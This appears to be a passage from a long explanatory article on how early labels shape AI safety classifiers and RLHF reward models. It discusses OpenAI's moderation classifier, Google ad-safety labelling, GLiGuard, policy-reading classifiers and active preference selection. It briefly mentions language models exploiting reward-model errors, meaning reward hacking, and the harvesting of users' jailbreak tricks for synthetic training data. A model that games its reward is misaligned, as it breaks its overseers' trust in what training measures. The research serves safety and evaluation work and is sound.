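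Neither study gave people different first batches and compared the resulting rules. In a direct test, two teams would each write guidelines from a different sample of the same comments, and new labellers would then apply both sets of guidelines to a third sample.

### A rule that changes after 500 labels

Suppose the forum has labelled 500 comments when its moderators decide that coded insults count as hate speech even without a slur. The labellers had marked 100 comments with slurs as hateful and the other 400, including 20 coded insults, as harmless. They then label another 500 comments with the same mix under the new rule. Relabelling costs 50 cents a comment, roughly what Rahman and colleagues paid.

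| What the forum does with the old labels | Labels available for training | Coded insults marked hateful | Coded insults marked harmless | Cost of relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | $0 |
| Drops them | 500 | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| Rechecks the 400 harmless ones | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | $200 |

If the forum keeps the old labels, a model that can't distinguish them from the new ones will probably score coded insults around 0.5. This is a poor result, but uncertainty sampling would at least select more coded insults for labeling, and the new labels would gradually outnumber the old.

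The problem is worse if a model trained on the first 500 labels chooses the second batch. Because 20 of those labels mark coded insults as harmless, the model might select only two more coded insults. The training set would then contain 20 marked harmless and 2 marked hateful, for a score of about 0.09. A model trained on that set would still apply the old rule after the moderators had dropped it.

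Dropping the old labels removes the contradiction but discards 480 labels that were still correct. Rechecking them costs more but keeps the correct ones. Since the new rule only adds to what counts as hateful, the 100 comments already marked hateful can stay as they are. The forum could save money by searching the other 400 for likely coded insults and rechecking only those, but any the search missed would stay in the training data labeled harmless. The old test labels also need to be dropped or rechecked, because otherwise coded insults that the new model correctly flags will be scored as errors and lower its measured precision.

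Lamaakal (2026) compared similar choices in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, using payment records, census data, network traffic and research papers. After the rule that defined the labels changed, the old model was 82.7% accurate on average. Updating it with only the most recent fifth of the records raised accuracy to 88.5%, while relabelling everything and retraining raised it to 92.8%. Re-evaluating only the 14.7% of records that the change seemed able to affect raised it to 92.3%.

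A computer applied most of the rules in that experiment, so relabelling needed no human judgement. The computer could also identify which items might need new labels. For example, if the limit for a suspicious payment falls from 5,000 to 3,000, only payments between those amounts can change category. The forum has no comparable way to find the coded insults among the 400 comments labelled harmless.

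Better records could have made the job easier. Kulesza and colleagues designed a labelling tool that lets people sort the items in each category into named groups and move a whole group later. If labellers had grouped the 20 coded insults together, the moderators could have changed all 20 labels with one decision. Amershi reports that people revised more labels and labelled more consistently with this kind of tool than with ordinary labelling. But the tool can't help with a kind of comment that nobody noticed was distinct.

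### The case for a fixed definition

Someone running a labelling project could object that guidelines exist to keep labels consistent. Contradictory labels make a category harder to learn, and a team whose members each privately revise the rule may produce worse data than one that keeps an imperfect rule. *ValiAssist* (2026) notes that criteria can also pile up until they overlap or conflict. Measuring change also requires a fixed definition. If the forum widens its rule in June, a rise in posts labelled hate speech that month may reflect only the new rule.

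Staying consistent with a bad early decision only makes the mistake easier for a model to learn. In a study by Shankar and colleagues, one practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't believe was bad, in order to match earlier grades. Random slips partly cancel out over many labels, but errors like these all skew the labels in the same direction, and they would pass a check on the labeller's consistency.

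A sensible compromise is to look at varied examples before settling the rule, keep the rule fixed within each batch, and record which version was used for each label. Another practitioner wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Twenty might be enough when faults are common. But for a class as rare as hate speech, 20 random comments would usually include no hateful ones, and 20 found by searching would have the same gaps as a seed set found by searching.

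## How do the first labels shape safety classifiers?

Researchers built many early datasets of abusive language by searching Twitter for particular words and topics, much as the forum did with its list of slurs. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned patterns that came from the searches as well as patterns of abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that "football" and "commentator" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse in one widely used dataset, because it contained many sexist tweets about women who commentate on sport. When they reduced biases like this one, classifiers scored much lower than earlier papers had reported. Scores fell most on datasets with more implicit abuse, which contains no openly abusive words.

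Lopsided data can also cause false alarms. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) studied toxicity models trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. The models learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. The researchers added harmless passages containing such words, taken from Wikipedia articles, to the training data. This reduced the false alarms without making the models worse overall.

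OpenAI had the same problem a few years later. An early version of its moderation classifier was highly confident that the phrase "black women." was hateful. Another version flagged "all immigrants.", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. Markov and colleagues responded with sentence templates that call some subject selfish or foolish. They labeled a sentence hateful if the subject was a group of people and harmless if it was an object, such as a black blanket. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score. Markov and colleagues attribute this to social bias in internet text, so the first labels may not be the only cause.

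These are examples of biased data, but they don't demonstrate lock-in. Wiegand's and Dixon's teams studied finished datasets, where no model was choosing what people labelled next. Demonstrating lock-in requires a known gap in the seed set, a model that helps choose which examples people label later, and a measurement of the gap after several rounds, ideally alongside a run where those examples are chosen at random. Silcock and Löwe's hate speech experiment comes close to this. OpenAI's account of its own system includes no equivalent test.

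A labelling loop also corrects false alarms like "black women." more easily than missed violations, because relevance feedback soon shows high-scoring text to a person.

### OpenAI's three streams

OpenAI's system chose random, high-scoring and uncertain samples of real traffic for labelling. If the first labelled data contained no coded insults and the first model scored such insults around 0.02, they could reach labellers only through the random samples.

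That stream could take a long time to find one. Suppose it supplied a third of the 2,000 labels in each round, and a fifth of hateful texts were coded insults. At the hate rate of 0.17% that Markov and colleagues measured, the expected number of coded insults per round would be

667 × 0.0017 × 0.2 ≈ 0.23,

or about one every four or five rounds. Random sampling prevents permanent lock-in here, but it could still leave the gap open for months. The real classifier might do better because OpenAI built it on a pretrained GPT model, which could score some coded insults high enough for the other streams to find them.

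To make its samples more varied, the team also grouped them by metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another got only ten times the weight. This would help with coded insults if they were concentrated in a small group, but not if they were spread evenly across the traffic.

Markov and colleagues did not try choosing examples for diversity because of the computation required. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that a clustering method collected more examples of rare categories, such as emergencies, from Reddit posts. The standard deviation of the number of examples per category was 41.4 for the clustering method, compared with 57.6 for random sampling and 65.3 for Core-Set. Similar counts across categories are only weak evidence of coverage, though, since all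 the examples in a category could be of one kind.

### Checks that depend on the same model

Labellers sometimes make mistakes even when they are given the right examples. To catch these mistakes, OpenAI's auditors reviewed two groups of samples in each category: ten that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the model scored above 50%. A random audit would have been less useful, since most samples are obviously harmless and nearly everyone labels them correctly. But the auditors would not see a coded insult that a labeller marked harmless and the model scored at 2%, because it falls into neither group.

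As another check, the team periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other half. Where a model's prediction differed from the label, the system flagged the sample. Auditors checked some of the flagged samples, and if more than 30% of those had the wrong label, people relabelled all the flagged samples.

This check works well for scattered mistakes. If 95 of 100 similar threats have the right label, a model trained on half of them will probably predict a different label for the other five. But if labellers had shared a misunderstanding and marked every coded insult harmless, both models would learn to do the same, and the check would miss the errors because it only finds labels that are inconsistent with the rest.

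### What real traffic repaired

Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI's classifier improved a great deal on its poor start, and not only at detecting self-harm. Markov and colleagues measured these scores on real traffic, with 1 for a perfect classifier:

| Category | About 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
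| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The later models clearly performed better than the early public data alone would have allowed. Markov and colleagues warn that academic data helps at the start but can make a classifier worse once there are enough good labels from real traffic. Developers can limit the influence of a bad seed set by eventually dropping it, but any later labels on examples that the first model selected would remain.

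Harassment remained difficult, either because the classifier still missed some kind of it altogether or because the category is simply hard to learn.

Adding synthetic examples did not always help. They improved the hate scores but lowered the score for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. For subcategories that were still rare after several rounds, the team prompted a language model with violations the team had already found, then had people label the new texts. Results improved noticeably, but texts that imitate known violations are unlikely to introduce a completely different kind.

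Deliberately trying to make the classifier fail can reveal errors that its scores don't show. OpenAI's team did this before each release and so discovered that the classifier could label "I hate black cats!" as hate. The same testing could find violations that the classifier misses, if someone thought to try examples of that kind.

The list of categories sets another limit. OpenAI's list covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. A fraudulent investment offer fits none of these, so a labeller who followed the list would mark it as safe even if the random stream selected it. More sampling would not help until someone added a category for fraud.

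### Google's few expert labels

Google Research (2025) announced a way to train ad-safety classifiers with up to 10,000 times less data. The first labels come from a large language model instead of a human-labelled seed set. Developers write a prompt that describes the unwanted content, such as clickbait, and the model uses it to label a large pool of ads as clickbait or benign.

Software then clusters the ads labelled clickbait and those labelled benign separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model has given similar ads different labels. Experts label examples from these overlaps, developers fine-tune the model on those labels, and the process repeats.

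*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), reports that after five or six rounds, about 250 to 450 expert labels had replaced roughly 100,000 labels from crowd workers, a 220- to 400-fold reduction. Agreement between the model and the experts was 55% to 65% higher. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title is the largest in Google's production systems.

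Google measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If a model and an expert agree on 90% of ads but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. Correcting for chance matters when most ads are benign, because a model that called everything benign would get a kappa of zero.

In this method, the prompt and the language model's prior knowledge serve as a seed set. The method is good at finding content that the model mislabels only some of the time, but it can miss content that the model always mislabels. Suppose the prompt doesn't describe a new kind of clickbait. If the model labels some of these ads clickbait and others benign, they will probably end up in an overlap, and experts will see them in the first round. If it labels them all benign and they don't resemble any known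 clickbait, there will be no overlap for the experts to review.

The first model probably gets a lot wrong. In *Efficient Training Data Reduction Using High-Fidelity Labels and Human Expertise*, badmonster notes that its true positive rate, or recall, is low. Clickbait also makes up less than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic, so the group the model labels benign starts out with many of the rare ads that the experts are supposed to find. Fine-tuning may bring some of them into an overlap in a later round, but it isn't guaranteed to.

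The measurements might not reveal such a gap either. The experts' labels serve both to train and to test the model, according to thenote.app's summary of the method. If all of them come from the overlaps, kappa can rise from round to round while the test set contains no examples of the missed kind. A random sample of 100,000 ads with noisier labels would include some. If 1% of ads were clickbait, the sample would contain about 1,000 clickbait ads, and about ten of those would be of a kind that made up 1% of all clickbait.

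A separate random sample would take little effort to add. Pinterest already draws one daily to estimate how often users see violations, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). Pinterest gives riskier content a higher chance of selection and corrects for this afterwards.

*Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant examples for a language model to use when judging an ad. Once somebody notices a new pattern of violation, Google can start enforcing against it within days, without waiting to retrain a classifier, but the system needs an example to retrieve.

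NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds* describes bad ads that got through, including some with fake virus warnings. This is evidence that Google's safeguards miss violations, but not evidence of lock-in, since the misses could have many causes besides the first labels.

A method that selects cases from a pool also can't find cases the pool doesn't contain. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) avoids this limit by generating test cases. One model proposes a case near the edge of a rule, an image generator produces it, and several raters vote on the label. Cases with split votes may need an expert or a clearer rule. This method can find violations that nobody has posted yet, if the model proposes them.

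### When one classifier's labels train the next

Developers can also skip most of the labelling by reusing an existing dataset. In May 2026, Fastino Labs released GLiGuard, a small classifier that checks prompts to language models and the models' responses. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (*GLiGuard*, 2026) trained it on WildGuardTrain, a 2024 dataset, and used that dataset's safe and unsafe labels unchanged.

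Models supplied most of the labels in the WildGuard dataset, although Zaratiana and colleagues call them human-annotated. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 83% of the dataset's 86,759 items are synthetic prompts, some with responses, and that GPT-4 labelled them. People who checked a sample of 500 items agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts and 82% of those for harmful responses.

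Another 1,888 items are real users' prompts, which Rao and colleagues labelled with OpenAI's Moderation API. This is the public version of the classifier that Markov and colleagues built, though OpenAI may have updated it by then. OpenAI's labellers therefore influenced the classifier, whose output became training labels for WildGuard and later for GLiGuard. These prompts make up 2% of the dataset, so their direct effect is probably small.

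The API had more influence on which examples existed. Rao and colleagues used it to find potentially harmful prompts in real conversations, and GPT-4 then extracted the tricks users had used to try to get around a model's safety training. Combinations of these tricks went into more than 31,000 synthetic prompts. If the API scored every prompt that used a particular trick as harmless, this process would miss that trick.

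### Why a safe label can't gain a category

GLiGuard also predicts what kind of harm a text involves, such as violence or a privacy violation. WildGuardTrain has no labels for this in the form that Zaratiana and colleagues needed, so they asked GPT-4.1 to assign one of 14 categories. To save money, they asked only about items with an unsafe label:

- If the first label is unsafe, the category is GPT-4.1's answer.
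- If the first label is safe, the category is "benign", and GPT-4.1 never receives the item.

In their study of GLiGuard's mistakes, Zaratiana and colleagues found a test prompt asking for a hit man that its dataset had labelled safe. If the training data contained the same mistake, the prompt would automatically be labelled "benign" without being passed to GPT-4.1, which would almost certainly have recognised it as violent. Replacing GPT-4.1 with a better model would therefore make no difference.

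When an item is wrongly labelled unsafe, GPT-4.1 receives it with that label and must assign it one of 14 kinds of harm, which include "other" but not "benign". One test dataset includes a question about how to "wipe out the competition" that is labelled unsafe. If that question had been in the training data, it would have received a harm category too.

GLiGuard uses its category prediction as a second check, flagging a text if either that or the safety prediction indicates harm. When an original label is wrong, GLiGuard learns the same mistake for both predictions, so the second check is less independent than it appears.

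The second check still raised F1 by 4.3 points on a set of plainly harmful prompts and by 3.2 points on HarmBench, a collection of attacks on language models, but it lowered F1 by 4 points on OpenAI's test data. Learning about categories evidently helped GLiGuard recognise some harmful prompts that the safety prediction missed. But if a whole kind of harmful prompt were labelled safe in the training data, there would be much less reason to expect the second check to catch it.

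Checking the safe items with GPT-4.1 as well would remove this source of error without new human labels. Checking only a random sample of them would cost less and show how many are mislabelled. The existing check of 500 items doesn't give that number, because the 8% disagreement on harmful prompts includes mistakes in both directions.

The design would preserve a blind spot if the original labels contained one, but the study doesn't show that they did. GLiGuard's most notable misses were harmful requests wrapped in elaborate stories. A shortage of disguised requests probably doesn't explain these misses, since WildGuardTrain contains nearly 16,000 harmful prompts rewritten with users' tricks. The model may simply be less accurate on long stories.

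Mistakes can spread in a similar way when systems copy one decision to many items. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model reviews one ad from each cluster and the decision applies to the whole cluster. This is efficient when the ads are alike, but a scam in a cluster of legitimate ads can get a harmless label without any review.

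### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some recent classifiers take the rule as an input. The forum could ask, "Does this comment attack people because of their religion?" and get a score without labelling any comments. If the moderators later decided to include coded insults, they could change the question immediately. The old labels would no longer determine what counts as hate speech, which removes one way that early mistakes can persist.

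Shieldstral, which Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Shieldstral*, works like this. The model reads a question and a text or image, then produces a raw score for "yes" and another for "no". The safety score is

exp(yes)/(exp(yes) + exp(no)),

and anything above 0.5 counts as a violation. If the raw score for "yes" is higher by 2, for example, the result is 0.88.

But the model has to learn how to apply a question to a text, and for this it needed about 54 million training samples. Calvi and colleagues tested versions with different training data on the same set of finely divided rules:

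| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Weighted combination of models | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

Every version of the model received the same written rules, so the rules alone can't explain why recall ranged from 0% to 95%. With public data only, the model missed more than half of the violations. Calvi and colleagues say that public datasets usually lack fine distinctions between categories. To fill this gap, they had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one.

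The test texts in this comparison came from the same language models as the generated training data, so familiarity with those models' style may explain some of the gain. On a separate test written by different models, the finished version of Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%. This is strong evidence that it can apply unfamiliar wording and categories, but weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of harm, because ten of the test's twelve broad areas have a rough counterpart in the training data.

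One step in preparing the public data could even create a blind spot. Many public datasets contain wrong labels, so Calvi and colleagues used a language model to check them and removed any sample where the model's label differed. This filter would usefully remove a coded insult that somebody had carelessly marked harmless. But it would also remove one that a careful labeller had correctly marked hateful if the checking model failed to detect the insult. The filter is most likely to remove examples that people can interpret better than the model can. Having people review a sample of the disputed cases would cost more but could save these labels.

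NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety also accepts a custom policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.85 on two tests of such policies, slightly ahead of the best competitor's 0.83. Scores ranged by policy from 0.72 in a scenario about games to 1.00 in one about language learning. Having the model reason before answering raised the games score to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film scenario from 0.86 to 0.73.

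Nemotron's training data still began with choices about what to collect. Its default categories come mostly from an earlier dataset called Aegis 2.0, with economic harm added. For one part of the data, annotators picked a category, looked for a suitable image in approved collections and wrote a prompt for it. A kind of harm missing from those collections, or that no annotator thought of, would not appear in that part of the data. Generated examples covered some of the rare cases.

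The same annotator labelled the prompt, image and response. A quality check and an audit of a random 10% of the annotations followed. The random audit is better than checking only what a model flags, but it can find mistakes only in material the project collected. Singh and colleagues warn that the model may miss harm expressed in less represented dialects, languages and cultural settings.

Google has tried using written descriptions to moderate images too. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people and language models write descriptions of forbidden images, and software compares those descriptions with the images in ads. The system doesn't need a large labelled dataset, but the list of descriptions can have gaps too.

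A written rule is most useful when the model can already interpret the content and only the definition of a violation has changed. If the forum's users start calling an ethnic group by the name of a vegetable, a model that has never seen the word used this way may misclassify the insult as a remark about food, even though a rule against ethnic insults covers it in principle. Once the moderators knew about the new usage, they could add the word to the policy, but they would also need to explain how to distinguish the insults from ordinary mentions of the vegetable.

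## How do the first comparisons shape a reward model?

A safety classifier sorts existing text, but a reward model also affects what a language model writes next. The first comparisons shape the reward model, and its scores then shape the answers people compare in the next round.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most existing systems are *offline*, meaning that developers collect comparisons once, from a fixed model, and train only on those first comparisons. In *online* collection, people keep comparing the trained model's newest output while training continues.

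*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used online collection. People taught simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by choosing between video clips one or two seconds long, and the first clips showed an untrained model acting at random. For the Atari games, the researchers trained the reward model on these clips for 200 passes before using its scores, to reduce the risk that the program would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

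### When length and accuracy vary together

Liu, Shi and Sun give a real example of a comparison in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa in a reply of more than thirty words, most of them advice to check the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also much longer.

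A reward model trained only on pairs like this has no way to work out which difference mattered. To see what it might learn, give every answer a length and an accuracy, and let the reward be

r = (length weight × length) + (accuracy weight × accuracy).

Liu and colleagues point out that fitting a linear reward like this to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers. Suppose the preferred answer in each of the first pairs is 2 units longer and 1 unit more accurate. Training starts with both weights at zero, and each step changes them in proportion to those differences, so the length weight grows twice as fast. If training stops at weights of (2, 1), the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 99% chance of being preferred.

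The same weights give these predictions for other pairs:

| First answer, compared with the second | Length difference | Accuracy difference | Score difference | Chance that people prefer the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate, against short and inaccurate | 2 | 1 | 5 | 99% |
| Short and accurate, against long and inaccurate | −2 | 1 | −3 | 5% |
| Slightly shorter but accurate, against inaccurate | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
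| Short and accurate, against long and accurate | −2 | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| No invented source, against an invented source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last pair gets 50% because none of the first pairs differed in whether an answer invented a source, so that feature has no weight. A real reward model might start with some weight on it from pretraining. Uncertainty sampling selects pairs with predictions near 50%, so it would send this pair to a labeller, and the new label would start to give the feature a weight. It would skip the short accurate answer at 5%, because the reward model's prediction there is confident, even though it is wrong. A feature that never varied in the first comparisons is therefore easier to correct than one that always varied along with something else.

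Uncertainty sampling could still correct the length weight slowly. It would select the third pair in the table, and if people preferred the accurate answer, one training step of size 1 would change the weights to (1.75, 1.5). The model's predicted chance that people prefer the short accurate answer would rise from 5% to 12%, and more such pairs would raise it further. So the error is most likely to last if the pool contains few such intermediate pairs, much as a missed cluster stays missed when no examples connect it to the labelled ones.

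Weights of (0, 5) would fit the first comparisons exactly as well as (2, 1), but they ignore length and give the short accurate answer a 99% chance of being preferred. The 5% prediction from (2, 1) therefore deserves very little confidence. Uncertainty sampling doesn't account for this because it uses only the prediction from one set of weights.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe a method that estimates a confidence interval for each pair's score difference and puts most effort into pairs whose interval includes zero. If the interval is wide but entirely above zero, the preferred answer is already clear and another label would add little. In the two-feature example, the interval for the short accurate answer should be wide enough to include zero, so this method should lead to a correction. Zhao and Jun report that it needed fewer labels than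 existing methods on real preference data. However, their theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features. Large reward models learn their own features, which makes their uncertainty much harder to estimate.

### What a second round corrects

Suppose the language model trained on these scores now writes only long answers. In the second round, people compare long accurate answers with long inaccurate ones. If developers keep training the same reward model, the new labels raise the accuracy weight but leave the length weight at 2, because both answers in each comparison are long. The reward model still predicts only a 2% chance that people will prefer a short accurate answer to a long accurate one, although nobody in the second round preferred an answer for its length.

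That is an extreme case. If the new answers still vary in length and people reject the longest ones as tedious, their choices will lower the weight the reward model gives to length. Retraining the model from scratch on both rounds would also help, because accuracy would then explain more of the choices than length.

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without a second round by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, with software supplying the labels. The reward model captured only part of the real goal. In the game Pong, the trained model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Early clips presumably showed many lost points and very few scored ones. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

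Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds with language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a small reward model on them, and used it to train a language model with 410 million parameters. A much larger reward model, used in place of people, labelled the comparisons and measured the quality of the answers.

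In the first round, over-optimizing the language model against the small reward model's scores made its answers much worse, as scored by the larger reward model. Later rounds narrowed the gap between the two reward models, most of all when Wolf and colleagues added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones. The early comparisons were therefore useful as part of a larger set, even though they had produced a poor reward model on their own. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some of the gap remained after four.

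The language model did not always recover when the reward model did. Its answers kept improving when Wolf and colleagues restarted it from its original weights in every round. When they instead continued from the previous round's weights, it went wrong again in the second round, and its average quality score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its output had also become less varied, which probably made the new comparisons less informative. Averaging the old and new weights helped in most runs but did not fix the worst ones.

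Early mistakes can also persist outside the labelled data. A language model that is trained further from its earlier weights can keep a bad behaviour even after the reward model stops rewarding it.

### Reward models that make the same mistake

A common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their predictions differ. People then compare the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If one model had weights of (2, 1) and another had (0, 5), they would give the short accurate answer chances of 5% and 99%, and this method would select the pair immediately. But reward models that start from the same weights and are trained on the same comparisons may all end up near (2, 1). They would then all give the answer a chance near 5%, and the method would skip the pair.

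Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and chose the clips on which the models' predictions varied most, a method they described as a crude approximation. Early results were mixed, and in some tasks the method worked worse than choosing clips at random.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried similar methods on summaries of Reddit posts. People had already compared almost 93,000 pairs, and each method chose 4,096 whose labels would be revealed. One method chose the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, another chose those on which the ensemble disagreed most, and a third picked one reward model at random each time and chose the pair it scored highest. None did significantly better than random selection.

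Part of the trouble with the first method may be that a prediction can be near 50% either because the reward model lacks data or because people are divided. When people are divided, another label adds little, because the next person could choose either answer. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is meant to identify where data is lacking, but it did so poorly when Gleave and Irving tested it with labels from a model whose preferences they knew exactly. The correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. They suspected that their reward models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained language model.

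Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested that explanation more directly in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). For each model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then made five reward models from each. On familiar data, the 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate. For one size, accuracy on the Reddit summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time.

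Reward models that shared a pretraining run also overrated the answers that the others scored highest. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models from five different pretraining runs worked better than an ensemble from a single run, and both worked better than a single reward model. But even the more varied ensemble had shared errors, which the language models learned to exploit. All its members had learned from the same comparisons, so different pretraining could not remove a bias in those comparisons.

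Later work supports this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining reward models reduces the problem when their errors are unbiased, but notes that models fine-tuned from the same base may develop correlated errors, which combining the models can't remove. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models and found that the model's size and starting weights affected performance most.

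### Choosing comparisons in 2026

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it is worth choosing comparisons carefully. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit. It used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer as having a high reward if training has made the model much more likely to produce it.

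At each step, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a judge model compared some pairs of them. Oh and colleagues chose these pairs either at random or with an active method, which first kept the prompts whose answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in the trained model's implied reward. They tested both methods on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges.

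With GPT-5-mini as the judge in the harmlessness test, the small model Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% of the time after training on actively selected pairs. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 86% and 79%. With a strong reward model as the judge, the differences between random and active selection were mostly small. Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection.

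Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With a safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered the model's average score on general ability tests by 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Only some of the three random runs collapsed, so choosing pairs carefully may prevent an occasional collapse even when it doesn't improve the typical result.

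*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found much larger benefits. The researchers collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models in 12 families. An ensemble predicted each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction, and a selection method used both to choose one pair for a judge model to compare. The researchers then used the finished set of comparisons to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with DPO.

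The table shows how much each selection method improved the scores of the same base model. The reward model's score comes from a benchmark called RewardBench 2, and the language model's is an average over four tests:

| How the pair was chosen | Gain for the reward model | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which answer is better (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
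| Two answers that both seem good (DTS) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| One answer that seems good and one that seems bad (DRTS) | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Always the same large model against the same small one (DeltaQwen) | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treated a difference as meaningful if it was at least 0.02 for the reward model or 0.008 for the language model. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than random selection for the reward model and worse for the language model. The successful methods selected pairs with a large gap in quality. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way than with 60,000 random pairs.

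The two studies agree that uncertainty alone is a poor guide. They differ on large gaps in estimated quality, probably in large part because they used different pools of answers. Answers from 30 models of very different sizes include many clear contrasts, but several answers from one model tend to be alike. The studies also estimated quality differently. Melikidze and colleagues used reward models that learned from the judge's labels, while Oh and colleagues used the trained model's own implied rewards, which may not match how the judge rates quality. Neither study varied these factors separately, so this explanation is only likely.

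Selecting pairs with large score gaps can also expose confident mistakes. In the two-feature example, the reward model scores the short accurate answer 3 points below the long inaccurate one, so this method would choose that pair before any pair near 50%. If people preferred the accurate answer, one training step of size 1 would raise the model's predicted chance of that preference from 5% to 85%. But if the same prompt also had a long accurate answer and a short inaccurate one, the method would choose that pair instead, because its gap would be 5 points. The label would then only confirm the existing weights.

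The last row of the table, DeltaQwen, is the most relevant to narrow first comparisons. It always pairs an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This produced the best language model, but a reward model far worse than one trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the lack of variety in the pairs. A reward model could do well on such pairs by learning to recognise the larger model's style, which would not help it compare answers from other sources. Some of the assumed labels must also have been wrong, so lack of variety may not be the only cause.

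Choosing comparisons by uncertainty worked better in a third experiment. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 9 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to one large reward model, then predicted which answer people would prefer in every possible pair. The system requested a label for the pair on which those predictions varied most, and updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons.

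With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline training with 200,000. Some of the gain came from online collection, which did much better than offline collection even when the system chose pairs at random. Asghari and colleagues project, by extrapolating from the curves, that the advantage would reach a thousandfold at a million comparisons.

Two features of the design may explain why uncertainty helped here and not in Gleave and Irving's experiment. Each small network included a random part that training never changed, which helps keep the ensemble from agreeing too quickly. The system also chose among fresh answers from the current model, many of them nearly the same in meaning. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral." Avoiding near-duplicate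 pairs saves labels, but this probably matters less when the answers come from 30 different models.

### Who makes the comparisons

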